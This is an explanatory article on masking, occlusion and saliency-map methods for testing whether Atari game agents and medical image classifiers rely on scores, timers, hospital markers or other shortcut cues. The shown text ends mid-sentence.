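# Masking and occlusion tests for agents that may read scores, timers and other on-screen elements

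## On-screen counters and the masking of still images

An agent that plays a video game from its screen receives the score, the timer and the row of spare lives along with the ball, the walls and the enemies. Masking and occlusion tests cover or alter part of that picture and measure the effect on the agent's output. Researchers use them to find out whether a trained system has learned the task or depends on some part of the display that only correlated with success during training. The method comes from work on image classifiers, and some of its clearest results come from medical imaging.

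### One frame of Breakout

Breakout is an Atari 2600 game that researchers commonly use to test such agents. A wall of bricks lines the top of the screen, a ball bounces below it, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play. The score and the number of lives left appear above the wall.

An agent is a trained system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action, here to move the paddle left, move it right or leave it alone. Its policy maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent receives a reward for each brick it destroys, and the return is the total reward from one episode, which is one full game. A single image cannot show which way the ball is travelling, so the agent's input is a frame stack, made up of the few most recent screen images. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stacking among the steps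 that prepare the pixels, along with converting the images to grey and shrinking them. A counter is normally still visible after these steps, and it appears in every image of the stack, so a mask has to cover it in each one.

The agent in much of the early work is the deep Q-network, or DQN, an image-processing neural network that outputs one number for each available action. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, an early attempt to work out what such networks learn, define the number in the usual way:

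Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

The r's are future rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number. That number is also its value estimate, the future reward it predicts from the present state. Training moves each prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

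This procedure does not restrict which pixels the network may use. Using anything in the picture that helps predict future reward reduces the training error, and counters often help. For example, an agent with one life left will probably collect less reward from then on than an agent with five, so the value estimate ought to depend on the lives display. The best paddle movement hardly depends on it. Covering the display could therefore change the value estimate considerably without changing the choice of action, so an experimenter who reports only one of the two will give an incomplete account of the effect.

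### Three things a counter can do

Some counters carry information that the task requires. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar shows how much is left. Surfacing with a rescued diver aboard refills the tank, while surfacing with none costs a life. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the few pixels showing whether a diver is aboard determine the best action. Even a perfect player would do worse with those pixels covered. In this game, the concern is an agent that doesn't use the oxygen bar. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a critical survey of claims about game-playing agents, quotes a report by Rupprecht and colleagues on a Seaquest agent that died mostly of suffocation.

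A counter can also serve as a clock. If a game runs the same way every time, an agent can earn reward by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, and it needs the screen only to tell how far along the sequence it is. A timer shows this directly, and a score that climbs on the same schedule in every game shows it nearly as well. In another passage that Atrey and colleagues reproduce, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions and had overfitted to its one opponent. They did not claim that the agent used the displayed score to keep its place in the series, and it could have used the positions of the ball and paddles just as well.

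The score also correlates directly with reward, rising during training at almost exactly the moments when reward arrives. The size of the increase may not match the reward, because DQN's training procedure clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that a large bonus and a small one count the same. An agent that depends on the score is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but stops doing so when conditions change.

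These roles can overlap in one display. In the racing game Enduro, the player must overtake a set number of cars each day, and the screen counts down how many remain. Once the count is complete, the player gets no reward until the next day starts. Yang and colleagues, whom Atrey and colleagues also quote, saw their agent stop playing in the interval. The countdown correlates with reward, but it also gives information that any good player would want. So a drop in performance after masking a counter does not by itself show that the agent had learned a shortcut, and testers first have to work out what the counter is for.

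### The score pixels

Zahavy and colleagues briefly raised the problem of the score near the end of their paper. In some Atari games, a player who clears the first screen gets a second that differs only in the displayed score. The paper puts the maximum score in Breakout at 896, or 448 for each of two walls. The best systems of the time reached about 450, so they cleared roughly one wall and then failed on a nearly identical screen.

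The score could plausibly cause this. On the first wall, a high score goes with few remaining bricks and little reward to come. A network that had learned this association would produce far too low a value estimate for a fresh wall shown with a score of 448. To look for such dependence, Zahavy and colleagues drew saliency maps, heat maps of how strongly each image region affects a model's output. They used the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, and in several games the digits of the score lit up. They took this as support for the claim that "DQN is basing its estimates using these pixels", and proposed training an agent that does not receive them.

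This evidence is suggestive but rather thin. The gradient indicates that a small change in the digits would change the value estimate. It doesn't show whether the agent's actions would change, or whether the digits contributed to the stall at 450. The same paper offers another possible explanation for the stall. Its analysis of Breakout found that the agent got stuck when few bricks remained, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that hit none of them. An agent with that habit would stall near the end of the first wall even with the score blanked out.

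Atrey and colleagues reprint the whole passage, including the proposal, in an appendix of claims drawn from saliency maps, and mark it as a claim made without a further experiment. The same appendix includes a claim by Mott and colleagues, who observed attention on the score in a different agent and listed the score among the task-relevant things in the scene, as an important factor in computing value. The two groups thus interpreted much the same pattern differently, as overfitting in the first case and competence in the second. A heat map can't settle this disagreement, because both groups agree on which part of the screen it highlights.

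### Hospital tokens

Diagnostic imaging poses a simpler version of the problem. A classifier takes one image and returns one probability, with no game to continue, and doctors know a fair amount about which parts of the image bear on the disease. The failure here is confounding, in which some feature accompanies the diagnosis in the data without being a sign of the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images from these two institutions. AUC, the study's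 measure of performance, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when each hospital was tested separately, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. To test whether the difference in pneumonia prevalence was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had just 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to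 attribute to chance.

The most obvious cue to the hospital was a small metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and which differs from one hospital to another. Covering this token, as one might cover an on-screen counter, would not have removed the information that identifies the hospital, because scanner settings and image compression leave traces throughout the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they divided its final layer into a grid of 49 cells, an average of about 36 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. These are not 36 independent clues, since each cell in a final layer draws on a good deal of the surrounding picture.

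Breakout has the same difficulty in a milder form. On the first wall, the score can be calculated by adding up the values of the missing bricks, so an agent that had learned the association between past and future points might show no change when the digits are masked.

### Hiding the marker, hiding the anatomy

Two masking tests can check for such confounds. An experimenter can hide the suspected marker and see whether accuracy falls, or hide the anatomy, where the legitimate evidence lies, and see whether accuracy stays high.

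*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a careful version of the first test, using coloured patches in skin-cancer images. The patches are elliptical colour calibration stickers that appear next to the lesion in many photographs in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive. In the set the researchers collected, 46% of the 19,298 benign images had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. They trained a standard classifier on these data and then, without changing the classifier, replaced each patch in the benign test images with artificial skin from an inpainting model, a network that fills a hole with plausible pixels.

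The predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of the altered images. Specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly classified as benign, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The effect is clear, but perhaps smaller than the lopsided data would suggest, because the rest of the image was enough for the classifier to label most of these lesions benign.

Adding patches where they didn't belong did far more damage than removing them, though both tests measured the same dependence. Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 361 malignant images, after excluding those where the patch would overlap the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier catches, dropped from 0.886 to 0.191. Hiding a marker reveals reliance on it only when the remaining evidence isn't enough to support the decision, so a small drop is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the marker.

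*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how the violet ink that surgeons draw on skin affects a network already approved as a medical device in Europe, using three image sets of 130 lesions each. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and its rate of false alarms, according to a trade-press account, Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

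Evaluators can also run the first test without a mask, by dropping the marked images from the evaluation. Chest drains are the standard case. They treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many X-rays of patients with the condition, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that performance on two public datasets fell when images with drains were excluded. This method leaves the pictures unaltered but compares different patients, so performance may fall only because those without a drain are harder to diagnose.

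All of these tests require the tester to suspect a particular feature, whereas the second kind requires only knowing where the legitimate evidence is. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied the second kind to 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions. They made five versions of the dataset: the full images, images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, images showing only the lungs, and images showing only the rectangle. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on every version.

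Networks trained and tested only on images without the lung rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 on each condition. A baseline that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.60 on pneumonia and 0.77 at best. So the images in this dataset contain diagnostic information outside the lungs. Networks trained on full images also use that information, since they did better on every condition when the lungs were removed than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, their scores on some conditions were close to chance.

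The remaining pixels may have held legitimate signs of disease, since fluid collects around the lungs and the heart stays visible when a mask follows the lungs' outline. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample. Of 35 instances of disease in images with the lungs hidden, the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The sample was small and had only one reader, but the networks performed far better than the resident.

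The same group's glaucoma test gave a more reassuring result, though the masks themselves may have influenced it. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested with the disc hidden had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while those that saw only the disc reached up to 0.78. This is roughly the pattern a sound classifier should produce. But when the researchers enlarged the masks slightly for one class of images and not the other, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the visible region, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A mask that traces an object's outline still reveals the object's shape and size. A simple precaution for a score display is to use one fixed rectangle, big enough for the longest number, so that the mask doesn't reveal how many digits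 it covers.

In a game, the equivalent of hiding the anatomy would be covering the ball, paddle and bricks while leaving the score visible. If the value estimate still rose and fell as before, the information would be coming from the score display.

### What to put in the hole

Every mask replaces what it removes with something else. If the network was not trained on anything like the result, its output may change because the image is unfamiliar, and that change will look the same as one caused by lost information. This is the unfamiliar-input effect. Atrey and colleagues explain it by how a game produces images. The game draws its screen from an underlying state, and no state produces a grey square over the score, so the trained network's response to one may not mean anything in particular.

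A strange fill can easily lower a classifier's accuracy, which can look like dependence on the marker it covers. It is much less likely to make a classifier accurate when the remaining image contains no useful information. An AUC that stays high after the lungs are masked is therefore harder to dismiss than one that drops after a sticker is masked, provided that the mask's shape doesn't reveal the label.

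Black is the simplest fill and often a poor one. Flat grey, or the average colour of the data, is less extreme but still leaves a featureless block with sharp edges. Blur keeps the general brightness and destroys the detail, though Nauta and colleagues cite an older warning that it can produce nonsensical results if a network has not seen blur in training. (The next section covers blur on Atari frames.) Cropping avoids a fill. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, a group whose networks had also learned to rely on the coloured stickers cropped them out where it could. A score at the top edge of a screen could be cropped out too, but this would change the size or position of everything else.

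Nauta and colleagues used realistic replacement, the method that comes closest to removing an object without leaving artifacts. To check for side effects, they inpainted random ellipses in images that had never contained a patch. Sensitivity fell only from 0.902 to 0.870, so inpainting by itself had little effect. They also ran an insertion test on a second classifier, trained on data from which they had removed every patch. This classifier should have had no reason to associate patches with anything, yet its sensitivity fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when patches were inserted. Inpainting the same spots caused no comparable drop, which rules out the explanation that the patches were covering something important. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were unfamiliar to this classifier. If they are right, some of the much larger drop in the original classifier could also come from the pasting,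 although that classifier had seen patches in training.

Recent work puts numbers on how much the fill matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied the standard way of grading saliency maps: delete image patches in the order in which a map ranks them, record the classifier's confidence after each 5% step, and take the area under the resulting curve. If a map is faithful, meaning that it picks out the regions which really drive the output, confidence should fall quickly and the area should be small. Deleting patches in random order gives the benchmark to beat. They ran this on a breast MRI classifier with several fills, and also with attention masking, which is possible only in transformer networks and removes a patch from the computation without painting anything over it. These are the areas for random deletion and for the two best maps:

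| What replaces the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real intensity | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White, far above any real intensity | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the same image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black fill, the best map is barely distinguishable from random deletion, whereas with attention masking the gap between them is 0.176. The order of the two leading maps also changes with the fill. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed-intensity fills create artefacts severe enough to overwhelm the comparison, and they recommend attention masking. The problem may be narrower than that, because filling with the darkest value in the image, which is also a fixed fill, separates the maps from chance nearly as well as attention masking does. Black fill seems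 to have done badly because its value lay far outside anything in a real scan. The study covers one dataset with 116 test samples and a classifier that was right 57% of the time on three classes, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight beyond it.

DQN is a convolutional network and has no attention to mask, so an experimenter who wants to cover the score must choose what to fill the area with. A small black patch may be harmless in a game with a black background, but whole black frames are riskier. An episode starts with no earlier images to stack, so DQN's designers filled the gap with black ones. Zahavy and colleagues found that the network represented these opening states as a separate group and assigned them wrong value estimates, even though it had seen black frames at the start of every game. They suggested repeating a real frame instead.

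The most realistic fill for a counter is another number, because the game could have drawn the resulting picture. But a wrong number gives the network false information, while a mask gives it none, so the two fills test different things. An agent might perform well with a missing score and badly with a wrong one, just as the skin classifier handled missing patches but failed on misplaced ones. Researchers can also remove the feature and retrain the network, which makes the fill familiar but produces a different network.

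### One output for one input

Each of the medical tests measures the difference between a trained model's output on a fixed image, f(x), and its output on an altered copy, f(x′), and may average that difference over thousands of images. The classifier's output affects neither the current X-ray nor the next patient's, so the difference in outputs is all the behaviour there is to measure.

The same procedure works on an agent. A tester can cover the score in one recorded frame stack and compare the value estimates or action probabilities with and without the mask. The problems described above with redundant cues and strange fills also apply to this single-frame test. It also can't show how the mask would affect later play, a limitation the medical version lacks. Atrey and colleagues stress that an agent selects actions in sequence, with effects that can interact over long stretches of play.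 A mask may lower the value estimate on every frame without ever changing which action ranks first, in which case the game proceeds exactly as before. Or it may change one close decision, so that the paddle ends up slightly further left, the ball comes off at another angle, and the agent then receives frames that the recording does not contain.

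## How occlusion and blur maps are made for Atari agents

To make an occlusion map, an experimenter repeats the single-frame test across the whole screen, masking one small region at a time, and colours each region by how much the output changed.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across images and recorded a classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A network can detect something without its output depending much on it, and an occlusion map measures only the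 dependence. An Atari agent's network could likewise contain units that respond to the digits of the score, even if its output depends little on them.

### Blurring one location

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted the idea to game-playing agents. Their agents use A3C, a method in which one network has two outputs. The "actor" gives a raw number, or logit, for each action, and a softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The "critic" gives the value estimate. The agent receives one grey 80 × 80 image at a time instead of a frame stack, and carries information from earlier images in a memory vector.

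Greydanus and colleagues avoided the grey square because it adds edges and a colour of its own. They blur the region instead, which they interpret as making the agent less certain of where things are. The procedure starts with a blurred copy, A, of the whole current frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A second image, the mask M, controls where the blur shows. Its values lie between 0 and 1 and follow a bell-shaped hill centred on the chosen location, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). The altered frame is a mixture of the two:

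I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result matches the blurred copy where M is near 1 and the original where M is near 0.

The network then runs on I′, with its memory from the previous step left as it was. (xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a reproduction in code, does this by feeding the stored memory back in with each altered frame.) The location gets two scores, one for the policy and one for the value estimate:

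S_π = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of logits, V is the value estimate, and the double bars mean that the differences between logits are squared and summed. Greydanus and colleagues compute the scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 reruns per frame. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the screen and overlay the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red. The number of reruns is a common complaint about such methods and one reason *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers.

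Some invented numbers show what happens at one location. Suppose the ball is there, and one of its pixels has brightness 0.9 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. If the mask is 0.8 at that pixel, its new brightness is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The neighbouring pixels change in the same way, each with its own mask value. Suppose that the logits for left, right and stay were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 before the change and are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5 after it, while the value estimate falls from 5.0 to 4.4. Then:

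S_π = ½ (0.6² + (−0.2)² + 0²) = 0.20

S_V = ½ (0.6²) = 0.18

The location is salient even though blurring it doesn't change the agent's most likely action, which is still to move left. Because the change is squared, the map also doesn't show whether the blur strengthened or weakened the agent's preference for moving left.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If blurring the lives display lowered all three logits by 1, S_π would be ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, more than seven times the score for the ball, but the agent would behave just as before. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did, but with logits, a bright blue patch over a counter doesn't necessarily mean that the counter affects the choice of action.

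### Black patches, missing objects and random masks

Other methods differ in what they put over the region and which output they read. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran several of them on DQN agents. Their version of plain occlusion moves a black square across the image and gives the pixels under it the score

S = 1 − Q(I′, a)

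where a is the action that the agent chose on the intact frame. After rescaling, this produces the same map as the drop in value, Q(I, a) − Q(I′, a), because the two differ by a constant. Unlike the blur score, it keeps its sign and ignores the other actions.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, cover whole objects. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a stored picture of each one over the screen to look for a match. They then paint the object over with the background colour, as if it had never been there, and compute

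w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the state without the object. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative w marks a bad one. This needs far fewer reruns than a grid, and it would remove a whole score display in one go. But someone has to supply the templates, and a score whose digits keep changing would need several. An object with no template gets no score, which is easy to mistake for a score of zero.

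Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a method for image classifiers, hide many regions at once. They draw a small grid of random zeros and ones, in which each cell is 1 with probability p, enlarge it smoothly so that it has no sharp edges, and shift it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask dims the hidden parts towards black. After N masks, a pixel λ gets the score

S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

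where f is the output of interest and E[M] is the average value of the masks. This is roughly the average output over the masks that left the pixel visible. Huber and colleagues used the Q-value of the chosen action as f, with 1,000 masks made from 8 × 8 grids and p at 0.5.

Hiding several things together helps with the redundancy described earlier, where the missing bricks in Breakout carry the same information as the score. Suppose a network outputs 10 if it receives either of two cues and 0 if it receives neither. Covering one cue at a time changes nothing, so a black-patch map shows neither cue. With random masks that hide each cue independently half the time, both are hidden in a quarter of the runs, and the average output is 7.5. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets a RISE score of 7.5, while a pixel in either cue gets 10, because the output is always 10 when that cue is visible. Since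 even an irrelevant pixel scores high, a RISE score means little by itself. Another drawback is that every test image is about half black, which is very different from anything the game produces.

### Isolating the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected in *Explain Your Move* that all these scores mix up reasons for an action with things that affect the situation in general. In their chess example, White's best move is a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different bishop move, which also changes the policy, even though the pawn has no bearing on the move the program played.

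Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), deals with these two cases separately. It first turns the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax and measures how much the preference for the chosen action â falls:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest, and compares these remaining preferences before and after the change. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new preferences from the old ones, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity term K:

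K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low if either of its terms is low, so a location scores highly only if covering it reduces the preference for the chosen action and leaves the balance among the other actions mostly unchanged.

If the invented numbers from the ball example are treated as Q-values, the preference for going left falls from 0.629 to 0.449, so Δp is 0.179. The balance between right and stay hardly changes, so D_KL is about 0.005 and K is about 0.995. The score is 0.30. If the mask instead lowers all three Q-values by 1, Δp and the score are both 0.

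The appendix of Huber and colleagues appears to define K as the divergence itself, not as 1 / (1 + D_KL). That would reverse its meaning, because a location would need to disturb the other actions to score well. The ball would score about 0.009 instead of 0.30. This may only be an error in the write-up, but anyone implementing SARFA should use the formula from Puri and colleagues.

The table compares the methods on a region that affects only the agent's overall estimate of its prospects, as a lives display might. Hiding the region lowers the output for each of three actions by 1.

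| Method | What covers the region | Output it reads | Score for this region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local blur, policy map | Blurred copy of the frame | All logits | 1.5 |
| Black patch | Black square | Q-value of the chosen action | 1 more than a region with no effect |
| Object masking | Background colour | Q-value of the chosen action | 1 |
| RISE, p = 0.5 | Black, in random combinations | Q-value of the chosen action | 0.5 more than a region with no effect |
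| SARFA | Any fill; blur in the original Atari tests | Preference for the chosen action, adjusted for the others | 0 |

Huber and colleagues report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score as relevant, while every other method they tested regularly highlighted it. They judged the maps by eye, but the result is what we would expect from the formulas if the score affects the agent's estimate of how well the game is going and has little effect on its next move. Whether a map shows reliance on the score can therefore depend on the formula as much as on the agent, and a SARFA map that leaves the score unmarked doesn't rule out that the score affects the value estimate.

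SARFA's softmax doesn't describe how a DQN acts, because a DQN usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also change the map. Puri and colleagues point out that SARFA removes things and therefore can't show the importance of something being absent. This limit applies to every method in the table, and it matters for status displays. In Seaquest, for example, an empty space on the screen indicates that the agent has no diver aboard. Blurring or blacking out an empty space changes almost nothing, so the map may be blank there when the display matters most.

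### A cue planted on purpose

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents they had deliberately trained to cheat. At each step, they marked a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" near the top of the frame, with a different position for each action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames, which an agent could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to use parts of the game such as the ball and paddle.

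The researchers did this in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and stopped training after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The blur maps showed the difference in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the overfit agents.

They then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge two Breakout agents, one of each kind. The students watched videos of both without maps and answered questions, then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they replied:

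| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students choosing the control agent rose from 11 to 18. The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used. Most named the ball for the overfit agent before they had the map, but 67.7% named the hint pixels once they had it. Some still named the ball because the map highlighted both in some frames.

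This is a modest improvement in a small group, and a quarter of the students still picked the cheating agent after seeing its map. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. Maps can also make people's judgements worse. When Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to forty players, those without a map solved 56.67% and those with a SARFA map solved 72.41%, but those with maps based on the scoring formulas of Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues solved only 40.84% and 24.60%, respectively. Helping people solve puzzles is a different goal from exposing an agent's shortcuts, but both studies test how people interpret maps.

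The planted cue is a more useful positive control than the survey. The experimenters added a small, local cue that could determine every decision, and the method detected it. The control agents' frames contained the same kind of marks, but the maps for those agents did not highlight them, so the method evidently doesn't respond to odd pixels at the top of the screen just because they are there.

A score or timer is a harder case than the planted hint. The hint gave the best action, so covering it should change the logits a great deal. A score carries almost no information about the best action in the current frame, and may affect only the value estimate. The agents in that experiment also learned by imitation, not from reward, and the experimenters knew where to look. Greydanus and colleagues call the example "contrived" in the 2017 workshop version of the paper. The experiment also compares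 maps without checking them against play. The researchers could have measured the dependence directly by showing an overfit agent the wrong hint and counting how often the agent followed it.

### Why a small counter can look too bright or too dark

The size of the mask affects how strongly the map highlights a counter. The hill-shaped mask that Greydanus and colleagues use is wide for an 80-pixel frame. If it peaks at 1, its weight is still 0.61 at five pixels from the centre and 0.14 at ten. When the mask is centred on a small counter, it also blurs whatever is beside the counter, and the map assigns the combined effect to the counter. Two adjacent displays, such as a score and a lives count, would be hard to separate. Enlarging the coarse grid to full size then spreads the colour further.

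A small mask has the opposite problem. Huber and colleagues chose black patches 2 pixels wide for their main tests. A patch of this size covers only part of a digit. If the agent can still identify the digit from the rest, every position gets a low score even if the agent depends on the number. A small patch can also turn one digit into another. In a blocky font on a black background, blacking out the middle stroke of an 8 leaves a 0, which gives the agent a wrong number instead of removing information.

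Blur hides some displays better than others. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels, a single bright pixel on black keeps about 2% of its brightness, and the centre of a 4 × 4 block keeps about a quarter. A long, wide gauge becomes fuzzy at the ends but barely changes in the middle. The agent may still be able to read its level to within a few pixels, so the agent's map will understate how much the gauge matters. Petsiuk and colleagues found blur too weak for a related purpose, observing that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the traces the blur leaves.

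Shrinking and cropping the screen can make a map misleading even when its values are correct. Researchers usually overlay the map on the original picture, where the digits are easy to read, but the agent may have received only a few grey smudges or no digits at all. The xaitk-saliency code follows the original preparation of the frames and keeps only rows 35 to 195 of Breakout's 210-row screen, which removes the score and lives above them. The overlay colours only the rows that the agent received, so the score stays dark in every frame, whatever the agent has learned. A dark score here means only that it was not tested, and an agent retrained on the full screen might rely on it heavily.

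The last difficulty is that Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, while the agent's memory still holds information from earlier ones. Blurring the ball removes new information because it has moved since the last frame, but the agent may remember the score, which usually hasn't changed. They tested memory separately by shrinking part of the memory vector by 1%, and found the largest effect on the policy in Pong and Breakout just before the ball reached the paddle. They describe this result as preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also can't show what the memory contains.

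A frame stack raises the same issue. Suppose a network reads a steady counter equally from all four frames and adds up the results. Covering the counter in only the newest frame changes the output by a quarter as much as covering it in all four. The blur method squares this change, so its score is one sixteenth of what it would be if the counter were covered in every frame.

Masking only one frame can also make the counter seem more important than it is. Suppose the network subtracts the previous frame from the newest one to detect when the score has just gone up. A steady counter adds nothing to the difference. If the mask covers it in the newest frame only, the difference shows a sudden change, and the map marks the counter as important. Covering the counter in all four frames would have had no effect. The mask therefore has to be the same in every frame of the stack. For an agent with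 memory, that means replaying the recorded episode from the beginning with the counter covered throughout, so that the memory never contains it.

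## Whether the maps reflect what the agent computes

People usually assume that an agent bases its decisions on the regions that a saliency map highlights. Huber and colleagues built their benchmark to test this assumption.

They used DQN agents for four Atari games. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. They used five methods to make maps for 1,000 frame stacks from each game. Four of the methods, black patches, local blur, RISE and SARFA, are described in the previous section. The fifth, LIME, divides the picture into patches of similar colour, blacks out many random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the agent's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's score is its weight in that model.

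The journal version of the benchmark (2022) gives the same SARFA formula as Puri and colleagues, so the different formula in the preprint by Huber and colleagues was probably a mistake.

### Scrambling the network

One of the benchmark's two checks, parameter randomisation, tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised it for image classifiers. The experimenter makes a map for the trained agent, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and makes a new map for the same input. The experimenter then also randomises the earlier layers, one by one back to the first, making a new map each time. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal as soon as the output layer is random. If it hardly changes, it may mostly show where the picture has bright objects and sharp edges.

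Huber and colleagues measured the similarity between the old and new maps by the ranking of the pixels, the structure within small windows, and the pattern of edges. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures. The researchers also reversed the sign of each new map and kept the higher of the two scores, so that a map whose signs had only flipped would still count as unchanged.

Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept a similar pattern of edges throughout, but this is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights are. The blur method had a more serious problem, since its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal features into a choice of action, so we can't learn much about the choice from a map that hardly depends on the layer.

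To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the method's score used only the output for the chosen action instead of the squared changes in all the outputs.

The original blur score can miss such changes. Suppose someone swaps the output weights for "left" and "right", so that the agent steers the wrong way. The map stays the same, because the score adds up the squared changes over all actions, and swapping two terms doesn't alter the total. Random output weights don't preserve the total exactly, but they also tend to turn a large change in the last hidden layer into a large total change in the outputs.

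### Uncovering the most important pixels first

The other check, the insertion metric, tests whether the pixels a map ranks highest have the largest effect on the output. It starts from a completely masked input and uncovers 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the experimenter records the agent's output for the action the map is meant to explain. If the map is good, the curve of these outputs should rise early and have a large area under it.

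Huber and colleagues ran this with two fills, black and random noise, and with two outputs. One output was the Q-value of the action, divided by its value for the intact picture. The other was the action's advantage, the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the average over all actions:

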